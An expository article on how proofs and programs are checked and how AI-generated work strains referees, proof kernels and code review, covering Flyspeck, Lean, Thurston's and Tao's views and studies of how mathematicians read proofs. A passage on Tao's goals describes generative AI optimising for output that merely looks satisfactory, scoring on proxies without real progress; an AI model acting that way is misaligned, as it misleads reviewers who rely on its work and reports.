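# Checking and Understanding AI-Generated Proofs and Code

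## How were proofs and programs checked before machines wrote them?

AI-generated proofs and code are mathematical arguments and computer programs written wholly or in part by an artificial intelligence system, usually a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Mathematicians use existing theorems to prove new ones, and programmers call functions that their colleagues wrote, so an error in one piece of work can spread to everything built on it. Both professions therefore ask someone other than the author to check new work before others rely on it. Mathematicians send papers to referees, software teams review one another's changes, and a minority in each field uses software that checks logical reasoning mechanically. These practices developed when people wrote all proofs and programs themselves.

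### Informal proofs and referees

A proof explains why a claim must hold every time, as The Indian Express put it in October 2026. Its example was the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying 4 + 6 and 10 + 12 only makes this plausible. To prove it, we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, because every even number is twice a whole number. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

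That is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Even here the writer leaves out the fact that m + n is a whole number and the rule (the distributive law) that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). Readers supply both without noticing. Mathematicians omit larger steps in research papers. The phrase "by a standard argument" may stand for a page that the author expects any specialist to reconstruct, and writing out every such page would obscure the idea that makes the proof work.

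In principle, a sceptic can demand the missing steps of a proof, all the way down to the axioms. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, suggest that this is why mathematicians are unusually able to agree on whether an argument is valid. Their example is Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, contradict themselves. Although the claim was far outside the mainstream, the dispute ended quickly when critics pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson accepted it and withdrew his claim.

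A journal editor typically sends a submission to between one and three experts, the referees, who advise on whether the result deserves publication and whether the proof seems right. A favourable report means that a competent specialist read the argument and found it convincing, not that they rederived every line. Klowden and Tao write that mistakes, minor and major, are common in the published literature, and that authors formally correct some of them while others are known only informally within the subfield. Papers in some fields now routinely run past a hundred pages, and referees do not always check these line by line unless the result is a prominent one. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, not a count. For one very prominent result, the referees did attempt a full check and left a detailed record of how far they got.

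### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Their text reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 candidates, and their computer programs ruled out every candidate that might have been denser than the pyramid.

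The *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most prestigious journals in the field, assigned twelve referees. Rerunning the programs would have settled little, because the referees needed to know whether the programs did what the argument required. The code with its inputs and outputs came to three gigabytes, far too much to inspect. So the referees made consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, studied the assumptions behind the code and held seminars that ran for whole academic years. The manuscript made this harder because it consisted of five papers, each a sort of laboratory report on one stage of the work, and the notation shifted between them.

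After about four years the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he and his colleagues were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. They had found no error, but they "just did not have the time or energy to verify everything comprehensively", as Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that eventually published the formal version, recalled in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017). Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof did not appear until 2006, still without complete certification. The *Annals* editors adopted a policy under which referees of computer-assisted proofs might not check the computer part line by line and would instead examine how the authors had guarded against error.

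The computer calculations were the main obstacle to checking the proof, but the review ended because the dozen qualified referees were no longer willing to go on reading. That can happen with any sufficiently long proof. Hales decided to do without referees altogether.

### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one "in which every logical inference has been checked", back to the axioms. Nobody does this by hand for a serious theorem. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language, inside a piece of software called a proof assistant, and the software does the checking. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a widely used one. Here is the theorem about even numbers in Lean:

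```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m : Nat, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Nat, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Nat, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the assumptions `ha` and `hb` are that a is twice some natural number m and b is twice some natural number n, and the claim is that a + b is twice some k. The last three lines are the proof. The two `obtain` lines introduce m and n. The final line gives m + n as the required k, substitutes 2m for a and 2n for b, and applies the distributive law. The prose left that last step to the reader, but the Lean proof cites it explicitly as `Nat.mul_add`, the law's name in Lean's library. If someone changes m + n to m + n + 1, Lean returns an error.

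Lean expands shortcuts such as `rw` into a longhand proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference in it. If the kernel is sound, bugs elsewhere in the system can't let a false theorem through, so developers keep kernels short and scrutinise them heavily. HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales chose, has a kernel of a few hundred lines, with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have rewritten its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

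The kernel's check covers the inferences and nothing else. Whether the first three lines above capture what a mathematician means by "even" is something a person has to judge by reading them. In this case that takes a minute. For the Kepler conjecture it takes rather longer, and Hales's team worked to keep the statement simple. They described a packing by the set V of centres of balls of radius 1, and proved that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius r is at most

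$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

Dividing by r³ gives, on the left, roughly the fraction of the sphere that the balls fill. On the right it gives π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error c/r that shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. (The team let c vary from packing to packing, a weaker claim than their argument supports.)

Hales announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003, and a large international group finished it in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and half a million lines. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that they corrected hundreds of small errors and one more significant error, in the hardest estimate of the original text. The computer confirmed the conjecture by checking a heavily revised proof, so they do not claim that the 1998 proof, or its code, was free of error. The new proof also depended on translating a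 statement by hand from one proof assistant to another, which Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

Formalising proofs took too long for most mathematicians, so ordinary papers continued to go to referees. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it informally. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn gave a higher estimate in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*: several days or even weeks for a single textbook page, once all the necessary definitions are in the computer.

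### One small change to a program

Software teams check much smaller pieces, and many more of them. Suppose an online shop delivers free of charge on orders of £50 or more, and a customer complains that she paid for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it:

```diff
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
      return 0
```

She also writes a test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer:

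```python
def test_order_of_exactly_fifty():
    assert delivery_charge(50) == 0
```

Then she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base that her colleagues review before it is merged. They see the removed line, the added line and her explanation. A server runs the new test and all the older ones, and they pass, so the program now gives the right answer on every input that somebody thought to test.

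The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or sends it back. The programmer's colleague asks whether `total` is the price before or after discount vouchers, which no test covers. The shop's rule applies to what the customer pays, but the function has been receiving the price before discounts. The programmer fixes this too and adds a test to check that a £55 order with a £10 voucher incurs the charge. The tests run again, the colleague approves the change, and the programmer merges it into the shared code.

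His approval gives about as much assurance as a referee's report. He read a few lines and the code around them, found them convincing, and caught a problem because he knew what the shop wanted. He did not prove that the function is right for every possible order. People have written such proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, and for seL4, the core of an operating system. But Hales and colleagues put both projects in the same class of size and complexity as Flyspeck, and no shop will do that much work to check a delivery charge.

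*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces code review from the formal inspections of the 1970s, held in person, through pair programming, where two developers write code together, to today's reviews, such as pull requests, which reviewers do with software tools at times they choose. The researchers asked 100 developers at five companies how long they spend on review. The median answer was about three hours a week, and the middle half of answers fell between two and six. These are the developers' own estimates, from companies the researchers picked, so they give little more than an order of magnitude. Three hours is a modest amount of time for review, whose purposes, according to Dorner and colleagues, have traditionally included spreading knowledge of the code through the team as well as catching defects.

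### Verification and comprehension

In a single reading, the reviewer at the shop helped to establish that the program does what it should, which is verification, and learned why it works well enough to explain, adapt or reuse it, which is comprehension. Verification usually brought comprehension with it, because for a long time the only way to check an argument was to follow it. But a proof can be verified without being understood, even when the theorem is as simple as "the sum of two even numbers is even". A Lean user can define an even number as one that leaves remainder 0 on division by 2, and then replace the whole proof with the single word `omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for this kind of arithmetic. The kernel accepts the result, but a reader who did not already know why the theorem holds would not learn it from the proof.

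Flyspeck offers the same experience on a larger scale. Hales and colleagues encourage readers to run the main part of the verification themselves, which takes about five hours on an ordinary processor. A reader who runs it and finds no error has verified that part of the proof without needing to understand any of its lemmas. In the newest and most extreme case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but Alpöge, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said he had published "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

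Hales had been in the opposite position. After years with his proof, "it had all become very obvious to me", he told Nautilus for its article *The Elegance of a Stupid Question*. Nobody doubts that he understood it better than anyone alive, but the original text still contained the error in its hardest estimate. The number theorist Peter Scholze was more cautious about a proof of his own. In 2020 he asked people who work on formalisation to check it because, according to Spektrum, no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. Half a year later they reported that the proof was correct.

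### Cheap writing, expensive reading

When people wrote proofs and programs themselves, the time it took to write them limited how much there was to check. Hales devoted his full effort to the Kepler conjecture for more than four years before he had a proof to submit, and the referees then worked on it for about four years. A programmer could write only so many changes in a week, so her colleagues could more or less keep up with reviewing them.

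That limit has now gone. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reported Tao as saying that the bottleneck has moved from having ideas to verifying and evaluating them. Finished manuscripts can also be produced in bulk, and OpenAI released 722 AI-generated ones on a single day in October 2026. Even formal proofs, once the most laborious kind of mathematical writing, can now be written quickly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had turned a simplified version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. This is the company's own account, and the underlying mathematics already existed, but Flyspeck's half a million lines took 20 work-years.

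Kernels can do some of the extra checking where a formal proof exists. The rest of the verification burden, the expert time and effort needed to check work produced by another person or a machine, falls on the same people as before. Of the developers Dorner and colleagues surveyed, 47 per cent expect to spend more time on code review in five years and 23 per cent expect to spend less. One predicted "an overwhelming amount of reading".

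## What are proofs and programs meant to give their readers?

How much of a proof or program people need to read depends on what they should get from it. A kernel can check a proof that only has to establish that a theorem is true, but somebody has to understand the proof if it also has to make people better at mathematics. Mathematicians argued about this in print in the early 1990s, long before machines could write research proofs, and they still often quote one side of that argument.

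### Jaffe, Quinn and Thurston

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), objected to a growing habit of presenting intuitive arguments, many inspired by physics, as finished proofs. They compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences, since a proof makes a claim reliable and the search for one often turns up new insights. Reliability mattered most to them, because mathematicians can build on a refereed paper without checking it again, and they could no longer do so if the literature contained even a few serious errors.

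Jaffe and Quinn also described the "dead area" that results when somebody claims a theorem but publishes only hints of the proof. Others can't tell which parts to rely on, and they have little reason to supply the missing details because mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result. Jaffe and Quinn's remedy was "truth in advertising", meaning that authors should label conjectures as conjectures and leave a major share of the credit to whoever proves them.

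One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had announced a far-reaching theorem about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that he had never fully published the proof, and that for many researchers his claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the question to start from is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He measured their success by whether people come to think about mathematics more clearly and effectively. He noted that people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they have no use for the printout. He saw the controversy over the four-colour theorem in the same way. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are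 enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Thurston thought that the objectors had little doubt the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why.

He used "understanding" to mean, among other things, having several ways to think about one object. A mathematician can picture the derivative of a function as the slope of a tangent, as the speed at an instant, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A reader would get hardly any of these pictures from the formal definition alone, though it is compatible with all of them.

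Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and he published the most important ones. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and on the lack of credit left for anybody else. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent informal notes to about 1,200 people, spent his time explaining the background, and was slow to publish proofs. Other people found proofs of their own, and the subject thrived. He concluded that they had wanted his ways of thinking much more than his proof.

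Thurston's account of foliations is awkward for Jaffe and Quinn. The theorems had published proofs, but mathematicians still left the field, partly for the reason Jaffe and Quinn themselves had given, that a big claim leaves no credit for those who come after. But this is Thurston's own recollection, and he was defending his conduct. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says that people who quote him often forget this context.

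Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the understanding Thurston described was enough to appreciate a subject, but usually not enough to apply it or develop it further. Most people, unlike Thurston, need the written details for that, they wrote. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas. In December 1993, Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that the details were still inconclusive. The experts had judged the ideas well, but the proof did contain a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994.

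### Tao's five goals

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) quotes Thurston's measure of success and reaches a similar position in a different way. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research tasks. He then states a goal for mathematical problem-solving, looks for a way to meet it without producing anything worthwhile, and revises the goal.

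Tao begins with the obvious goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. Mathematicians knew long before AI that this goal was inadequate, because it rewards wrong solutions. Tao remarks that any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis. So the goal becomes to solve problems and verify the solutions.

Kernels can now do much of that work, but a different failure has appeared, in which nobody understands a long, correct proof, including the people who prompted the AI to write it. Tao points to an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. By August it held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. Some submitters had said they were unqualified to do so. These proofs lack verification as well as comprehension, so Alpöge's formally checked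 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a clearer example of this failure.

Tao therefore adds that authors must communicate their results clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand them. He finds that current AI tools write with nearly flawless grammar and formatting, but dwell on trivialities, hurry past the new part of the argument, and often fail to relate it to earlier work. He expects them to improve, but warns that text that reads too smoothly can hide the places where readers should slow down.

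Even a clear and correct paper contributes little if nobody takes it up. The fourth version of the goal therefore also requires other mathematicians to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, whereas it is at present rather hard to see how an AI system arrived at a proof. But neither authors nor their tools can secure acceptance alone, because it depends on other people.

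The final version adds that the result should enter the definitive theory of its field, in the form that textbooks teach. Wrong proofs forced the demand for verification, but no such obvious failure forces this step. Tao observes that after a theorem is published, later mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to related results, and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this slow stage the most valuable. Many applications are possible only after it, and the AI systems themselves learned from the theories it produced.

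Until recently, nobody had much need to spell out these goals, because the number of problems solved was a fair proxy for the rest. A person who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which students then learned and somebody eventually explained in a textbook. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, which he quotes in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If people and machines work only to raise the number of solved problems, they will find ways to do it that neglect the other goals.

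Tao expects AI to make this worse for two reasons. Generative systems are built to produce output that appears satisfactory, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements they can announce. The first reason applies less to formal proofs, because a kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how convincing it looks, but people may still not understand a proof that is correct. Tao argues from long experience of the profession and does not measure how far the goals have already diverged.

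### The theorem economy

David Bessis's April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy* is about how hard it is to give up proxies when careers depend on them. Bessis is a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning company. He argues that mathematicians create value by finding good concepts but get jobs and prizes for proving theorems. This worked well enough because major theorems are so hard for people to prove that each one required a new idea that others could also use.

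He gives his own work as an example. He became known for solving a classical problem in his field, but the solution depended on a definition from another paper of his, which he never submitted to a journal. He says that finding the definition was the better piece of mathematics, but that he got the credit for the theorem. When people did the mathematics, the definition and the theorem at least came from the same person. An AI system may prove the theorem without producing a usable concept. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product".

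Bessis's main example is the work of a start-up called Math Inc. Early in 2026 it used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's work on the sphere-packing problem in 8 and 24 dimensions, a higher-dimensional relative of the Kepler conjecture, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. Volunteers who contribute to Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, had been working on the same theorems for years, and they were furious. The code was correct, but its definitions and intermediate results weren't in a form that anyone else could build on, so somebody would have to rewrite it after Math Inc. had already taken the credit for being first.

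This is the kind of dead area Jaffe and Quinn described, except that it formed around a proof that leaves out no inference. Bessis tells the story largely from the volunteers' side, but it suggests that a field can suffer the damage Jaffe and Quinn feared even when the proof is complete, because much of that damage comes from how mathematicians give credit.

He also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and mathematicians looking like sore losers when they complained that they couldn't read it. He didn't expect events to happen exactly that way. Alpöge's proof is more than eight times as long as the one he imagined.

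The dispute reached the newspapers in September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight, and that the processes behind it "invariably take time and are based on human interaction".

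The signatories make a historical argument close to Tao's in the full text, which the Romanian outlet Digi24 translated in *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*. They argue that the solution of a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new methods, which the community then studied at length. They object to companies that treat the same problems as benchmarks. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

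### Answers that nobody understands

Plenty of people need a result but not its proof. Thurston said that mathematicians sometimes want an accepted theorem they can quote and rely on, without wanting to learn the argument. The Riemann Hypothesis shows how useful this can be. Jaffe and Quinn described a style of work in which people assume that a famous conjecture is true and prove what follows from it. Once somebody proves the conjecture, all of those conditional results become theorems, even if nobody can follow the proof.

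Applications make the case stronger. Bessis insists on intelligibility, but he thinks it entirely rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations that describe plasma in a fusion reactor if that brings practical reactors sooner, even if understanding came a century or two later. In chess, Klowden and Tao write, machines came to beat the masters by mechanically exploring trees of possible moves. A player who follows an engine's advice wins the game whether or not any grandmaster can explain the move. Players can still study an unexplained move, and they are better placed to find out why it works once they know that it does.

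Some mathematicians also reject the idea that understanding has to come first. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign the declaration and explained himself in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and he later understood polynomials much better for having failed. But he sees a spectrum among mathematicians. At one end they solve problems in order to understand, and at the other they want understanding because it helps them to solve problems. Gowers doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. (He has had early and free access to OpenAI's models but says that the company has never paid him.)

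Timothy Nguyen, who works on AI at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the matter, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard of understanding has always changed. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages written over decades. Mathematicians accept it although no individual can fully absorb it. He thinks that if a community can divide the understanding of a human proof among its members, it can do the same for a machine's.

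These arguments show that a verified answer can be valuable on its own, sometimes enormously, depending on the theorem. Engineers are waiting for results about plasma equations, and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would establish the results that are conditional on it. But Thurston, in a passage that Bessis quotes, doubted that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mattered much and put its importance in the mathematics that people developed while trying to prove it. In all these examples, the statement is enough for someone who only wants to quote the theorem. Someone who wants to prove a slightly different theorem also needs to know which part of the argument did the heavy lifting, in Klowden and Tao's phrase, and whether it would still work after the change. Programmers face this problem constantly, while chess players rarely do, because a move has no further use once the game ends.

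### What programmers know that the code doesn't contain

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a claim about software that closely resembles Thurston's about mathematics. He argued that the essential thing programmers build is their own understanding of the program, which he called a theory. People who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the parts of the world it deals with and why each part of the program is as it is, and they can see how to change it to meet a new request. The reviewer at the online shop who asked about discount vouchers was drawing on this kind of knowledge, which was in neither the changed line nor the tests.

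Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and the original programmers' advice, but still proposed several major additions that ignored the facilities already built into the design and would have spoiled its simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other people had maintained the compiler without the original group's help, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made that structure useless.

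Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He thought that nobody could fully rebuild the theory from documents alone, and that a new team would often do better to start again. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a couple of cases in his own experience, and programmers do take over unfamiliar code and keep it going. But in his compiler case, the second group's additions could have worked perfectly well and still have made every later change harder, which tests would have missed.

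Code review is one way such knowledge passes from one person to another. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied the practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed and interviewed developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only about 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, and most of these were small logic errors. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept team members aware of each other's work, and produced alternative solutions. The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it.

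The percentages should be interpreted with care, because catching one serious defect may justify a hundred reviews, and a reviewer who understands and approves a change may leave no comment. All the participants also worked for one company. Still, a count of bugs caught leaves out much of what the teams got from these reviews, just as a count of theorems leaves out what Thurston's colleagues got from his notes.

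### Where the two fields part

Software has users who never read it. The shop's customers benefit from a correct delivery charge without knowing about the function that calculates it, and they would benefit just as much if its programmers had forgotten how it works. Bessis uses this to distinguish ordinary code, which has to run and satisfy its users, from mathematics written in Lean. A Lean proof, once checked, sits in a library until somebody needs it for another theorem, so its only user is "the future of mathematics". He overstates the difference for theorems that engineers can apply immediately, but it holds for most of pure mathematics.

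Using a program also exposes some of its mistakes. The customer with the £50 order noticed that something was wrong and complained, but a faulty lemma doesn't affect anyone in this way. Use doesn't guarantee quality, though. Thurston observed that large programs always seem to contain bugs, however carefully people write and test them. The shop's mistake over vouchers could have gone unnoticed for years because it let customers off a charge.

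Programs also change far more than theorems do. When the shop alters its delivery rules, somebody has to understand enough of the function to change it safely. The team that maintains the code needs this understanding for as long as it keeps the code. Mathematicians want understanding to spread through a whole field and eventually into its textbooks, but few programs need to be understood that widely. A script that someone runs once and deletes can do everything its owner wanted without anyone reading it, whereas a formally verified proof that nobody reads has, by Tao's reckoning, completed only two of five stages.

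## What tells a reader where to check carefully, and how could polish remove it?

Most new proofs and nearly all new programs never go through a kernel, so somebody has to read them, and nobody can read everything with the same care. A referee with a 60-page paper may read 20 pages in an evening and then spend a week on one lemma. She will probably miss any error in those 20 pages, so it matters a great deal how she chooses what to read closely.

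Reviewers of human-written proofs and programs check more slowly where cues in the text, or facts about its author, suggest an error is more likely. The worry is that AI-generated work makes it harder to choose where to check carefully. AI systems write with the same polish from beginning to end, so the cues are either missing or unrelated to where the errors are. A reviewer who spends as long on AI-generated work as on a person's then catches fewer errors, even if the AI-generated work contains no more of them.

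This hypothesis doesn't require AI systems to make more mistakes than people. It would be wrong if reviewers paid little attention to cues, or if the cues had never been much use. It would also be wrong if the cues that matter came from the reviewer's own knowledge of the subject, because polishing the text can't remove that knowledge.

### How mathematicians read a short proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory. He presented four of the arguments as students' work and four as something a mathematician might send to an expository journal. Seven of the eight mathematicians first worked out the structure of each argument, mainly by looking at what it assumed, and then went through it line by line.

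They did not give every line the same attention. Between them they read 225 assertions that could have been wrong, and they accepted 122 of these, just over half, immediately and without comment. They rejected 20, couldn't decide about six, and stopped to think about the other 77 before accepting them. Even then they constructed a proper proof of the step in only 15 cases. More often they found an informal reason, and in 19 cases they relied on examples. One participant had to judge the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. He worked out that 3² + 1 is 10, said "yeah, that seems fine", and moved on. (The claim is true.)

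Six of the eight readers said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's, and four said they would be more ready to assume that a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One of them usually takes something strange in a student's proof for nonsense, but in a colleague's proof he "will try to look deeper". So the reader needs to know who wrote an odd line to decide whether to stop reading or work harder to understand it.

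Weber's participants spent at most twenty minutes on any proof, and none of them specialised in number theory. They also had to describe their own thinking, which people often do badly. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded eye movements instead. They showed six short arguments to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University and asked which were valid. The mathematicians' eyes moved from one line to another about 79 times per proof, and the students' about 53 times. Most of the difference came from moving back and forth between neighbouring lines, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

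In one study, mathematicians and students read a nine-line argument that included the false statement that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55 per cent of the students did. The mathematicians looked back and forth between two lines much more when the second needed a reason than when it didn't, and this contrast was weaker among the students. So experts with as much time as they wanted could find an error in nine lines even though it was stated as flatly as everything else. The hypothesis about polish applies only to texts too long to read in this way.

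In another of the six arguments, a phrase made one mathematician suspicious. "It's that little line, 'By the properties of e . . .' that got me thinking," the mathematician said, and then complained about assumptions "hidden under the hood". Even a phrase this short can be a cue to check carefully, because although it contains no mistake, it is the sort of phrase authors use to cover a gap.

Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before they read it. Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). According to Inglis and Alcock (2018), 92 per cent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas first. But the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study did not look at the last line until about half their reading time had passed, which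 is late for someone who skims. One said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. Weber and Mejía-Ramos then analysed the same recordings differently and found frequent skimming. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that the new analysis rested on an invalid assumption.

The survey and the experiment may not conflict, since people mostly read a published proof to understand it, while the Loughborough participants were looking for mistakes in proofs too short to need skimming. A reader who skims could use cues to choose which pages to return to, and one who reads in order could slow down at each cue.

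### What referees do with a long one

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), the sociologist Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight publishers' employees, and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters. His interviewees told him that referees typically don't read a paper line by line. They often know where its "key places" are and check those in detail, along with anything that seems suspicious. Greiffenhagen also summarises similar findings from Andersen's earlier interviews with seven mathematicians. Her referees compared a result with what they already knew, and typically went into detail only where it looked surprising or suspicious.

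Referees also take the author's reputation into account, since mathematics journals usually tell them who wrote the paper. For Greiffenhagen's interviewees, an author has a track record only in certain areas, and someone who keeps submitting sloppy papers gets a bad one. When the American Mathematical Society experimented in the 1970s with hiding authors' names, some mathematicians objected that this would make refereeing impossible. The society waited almost fifty years before trying again, in two of its journals. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result on somebody's authority, and sometimes aren't fully convinced by a proof they have read.

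Greiffenhagen reports that referees only rarely find a straightforward mistake. Far more often, they find a passage they can't follow and ask the author to explain it. Usually the author can fill the gap, but occasionally the attempt leads the author to withdraw the paper. A referee's confusion is therefore one of the main ways errors come to light. If the writing were smooth enough to hide a gap, the referee wouldn't be confused and so wouldn't know to ask about it.

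Most of this evidence comes from editors of highly ranked journals describing what referees do. The eye-tracking results are a reason not to take such descriptions too literally. Still, the interviews are consistent with Weber's observation that his participants accepted 122 assertions on sight. Mathematicians rely partly on cues to decide where to check carefully.

### Smell, howlers and a hundred papers a day

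Klowden and Tao use "smell" to mean the first impression an argument makes on an experienced mathematician, before she has checked any individual step and perhaps without her noticing. They suggest that smell works because mathematical abilities tend to go together. People with good intuition tend to write largely correct proofs with repairable errors, while people without it usually make enough superficial mistakes to raise suspicion before the reader has located the flaw. A proof also smells better if the author explains why it works and which parts are new, because a local slip in an argument with a clear strategy is more likely to be repairable. They add that, as papers grow longer, mathematicians rely on smell more than they should.

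Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, and would "emphasize the wrong things", but "AI has broken that signal". Readers can no longer tell much about the quality of the mathematics from the quality of the prose.

Even an obvious error is harder to interpret when an AI system makes it. If a person wrote on page 2 that all odd numbers are prime, a referee could safely ignore page 30. Klowden and Tao use this mistake as an example of what an AI system can assert in the middle of an apparently flawless argument. Such a mistake often ruins the argument beyond repair, but the same system may also solve a problem that human experts can't. Readers therefore can't infer from one basic error that the system's other work is worthless, or from a page of sophisticated reasoning that the next line won't be absurd. In The Decoder's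 *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao says that the errors are often subtle until someone spots them, then turn out to be "really stupid", and that no human would have made them.

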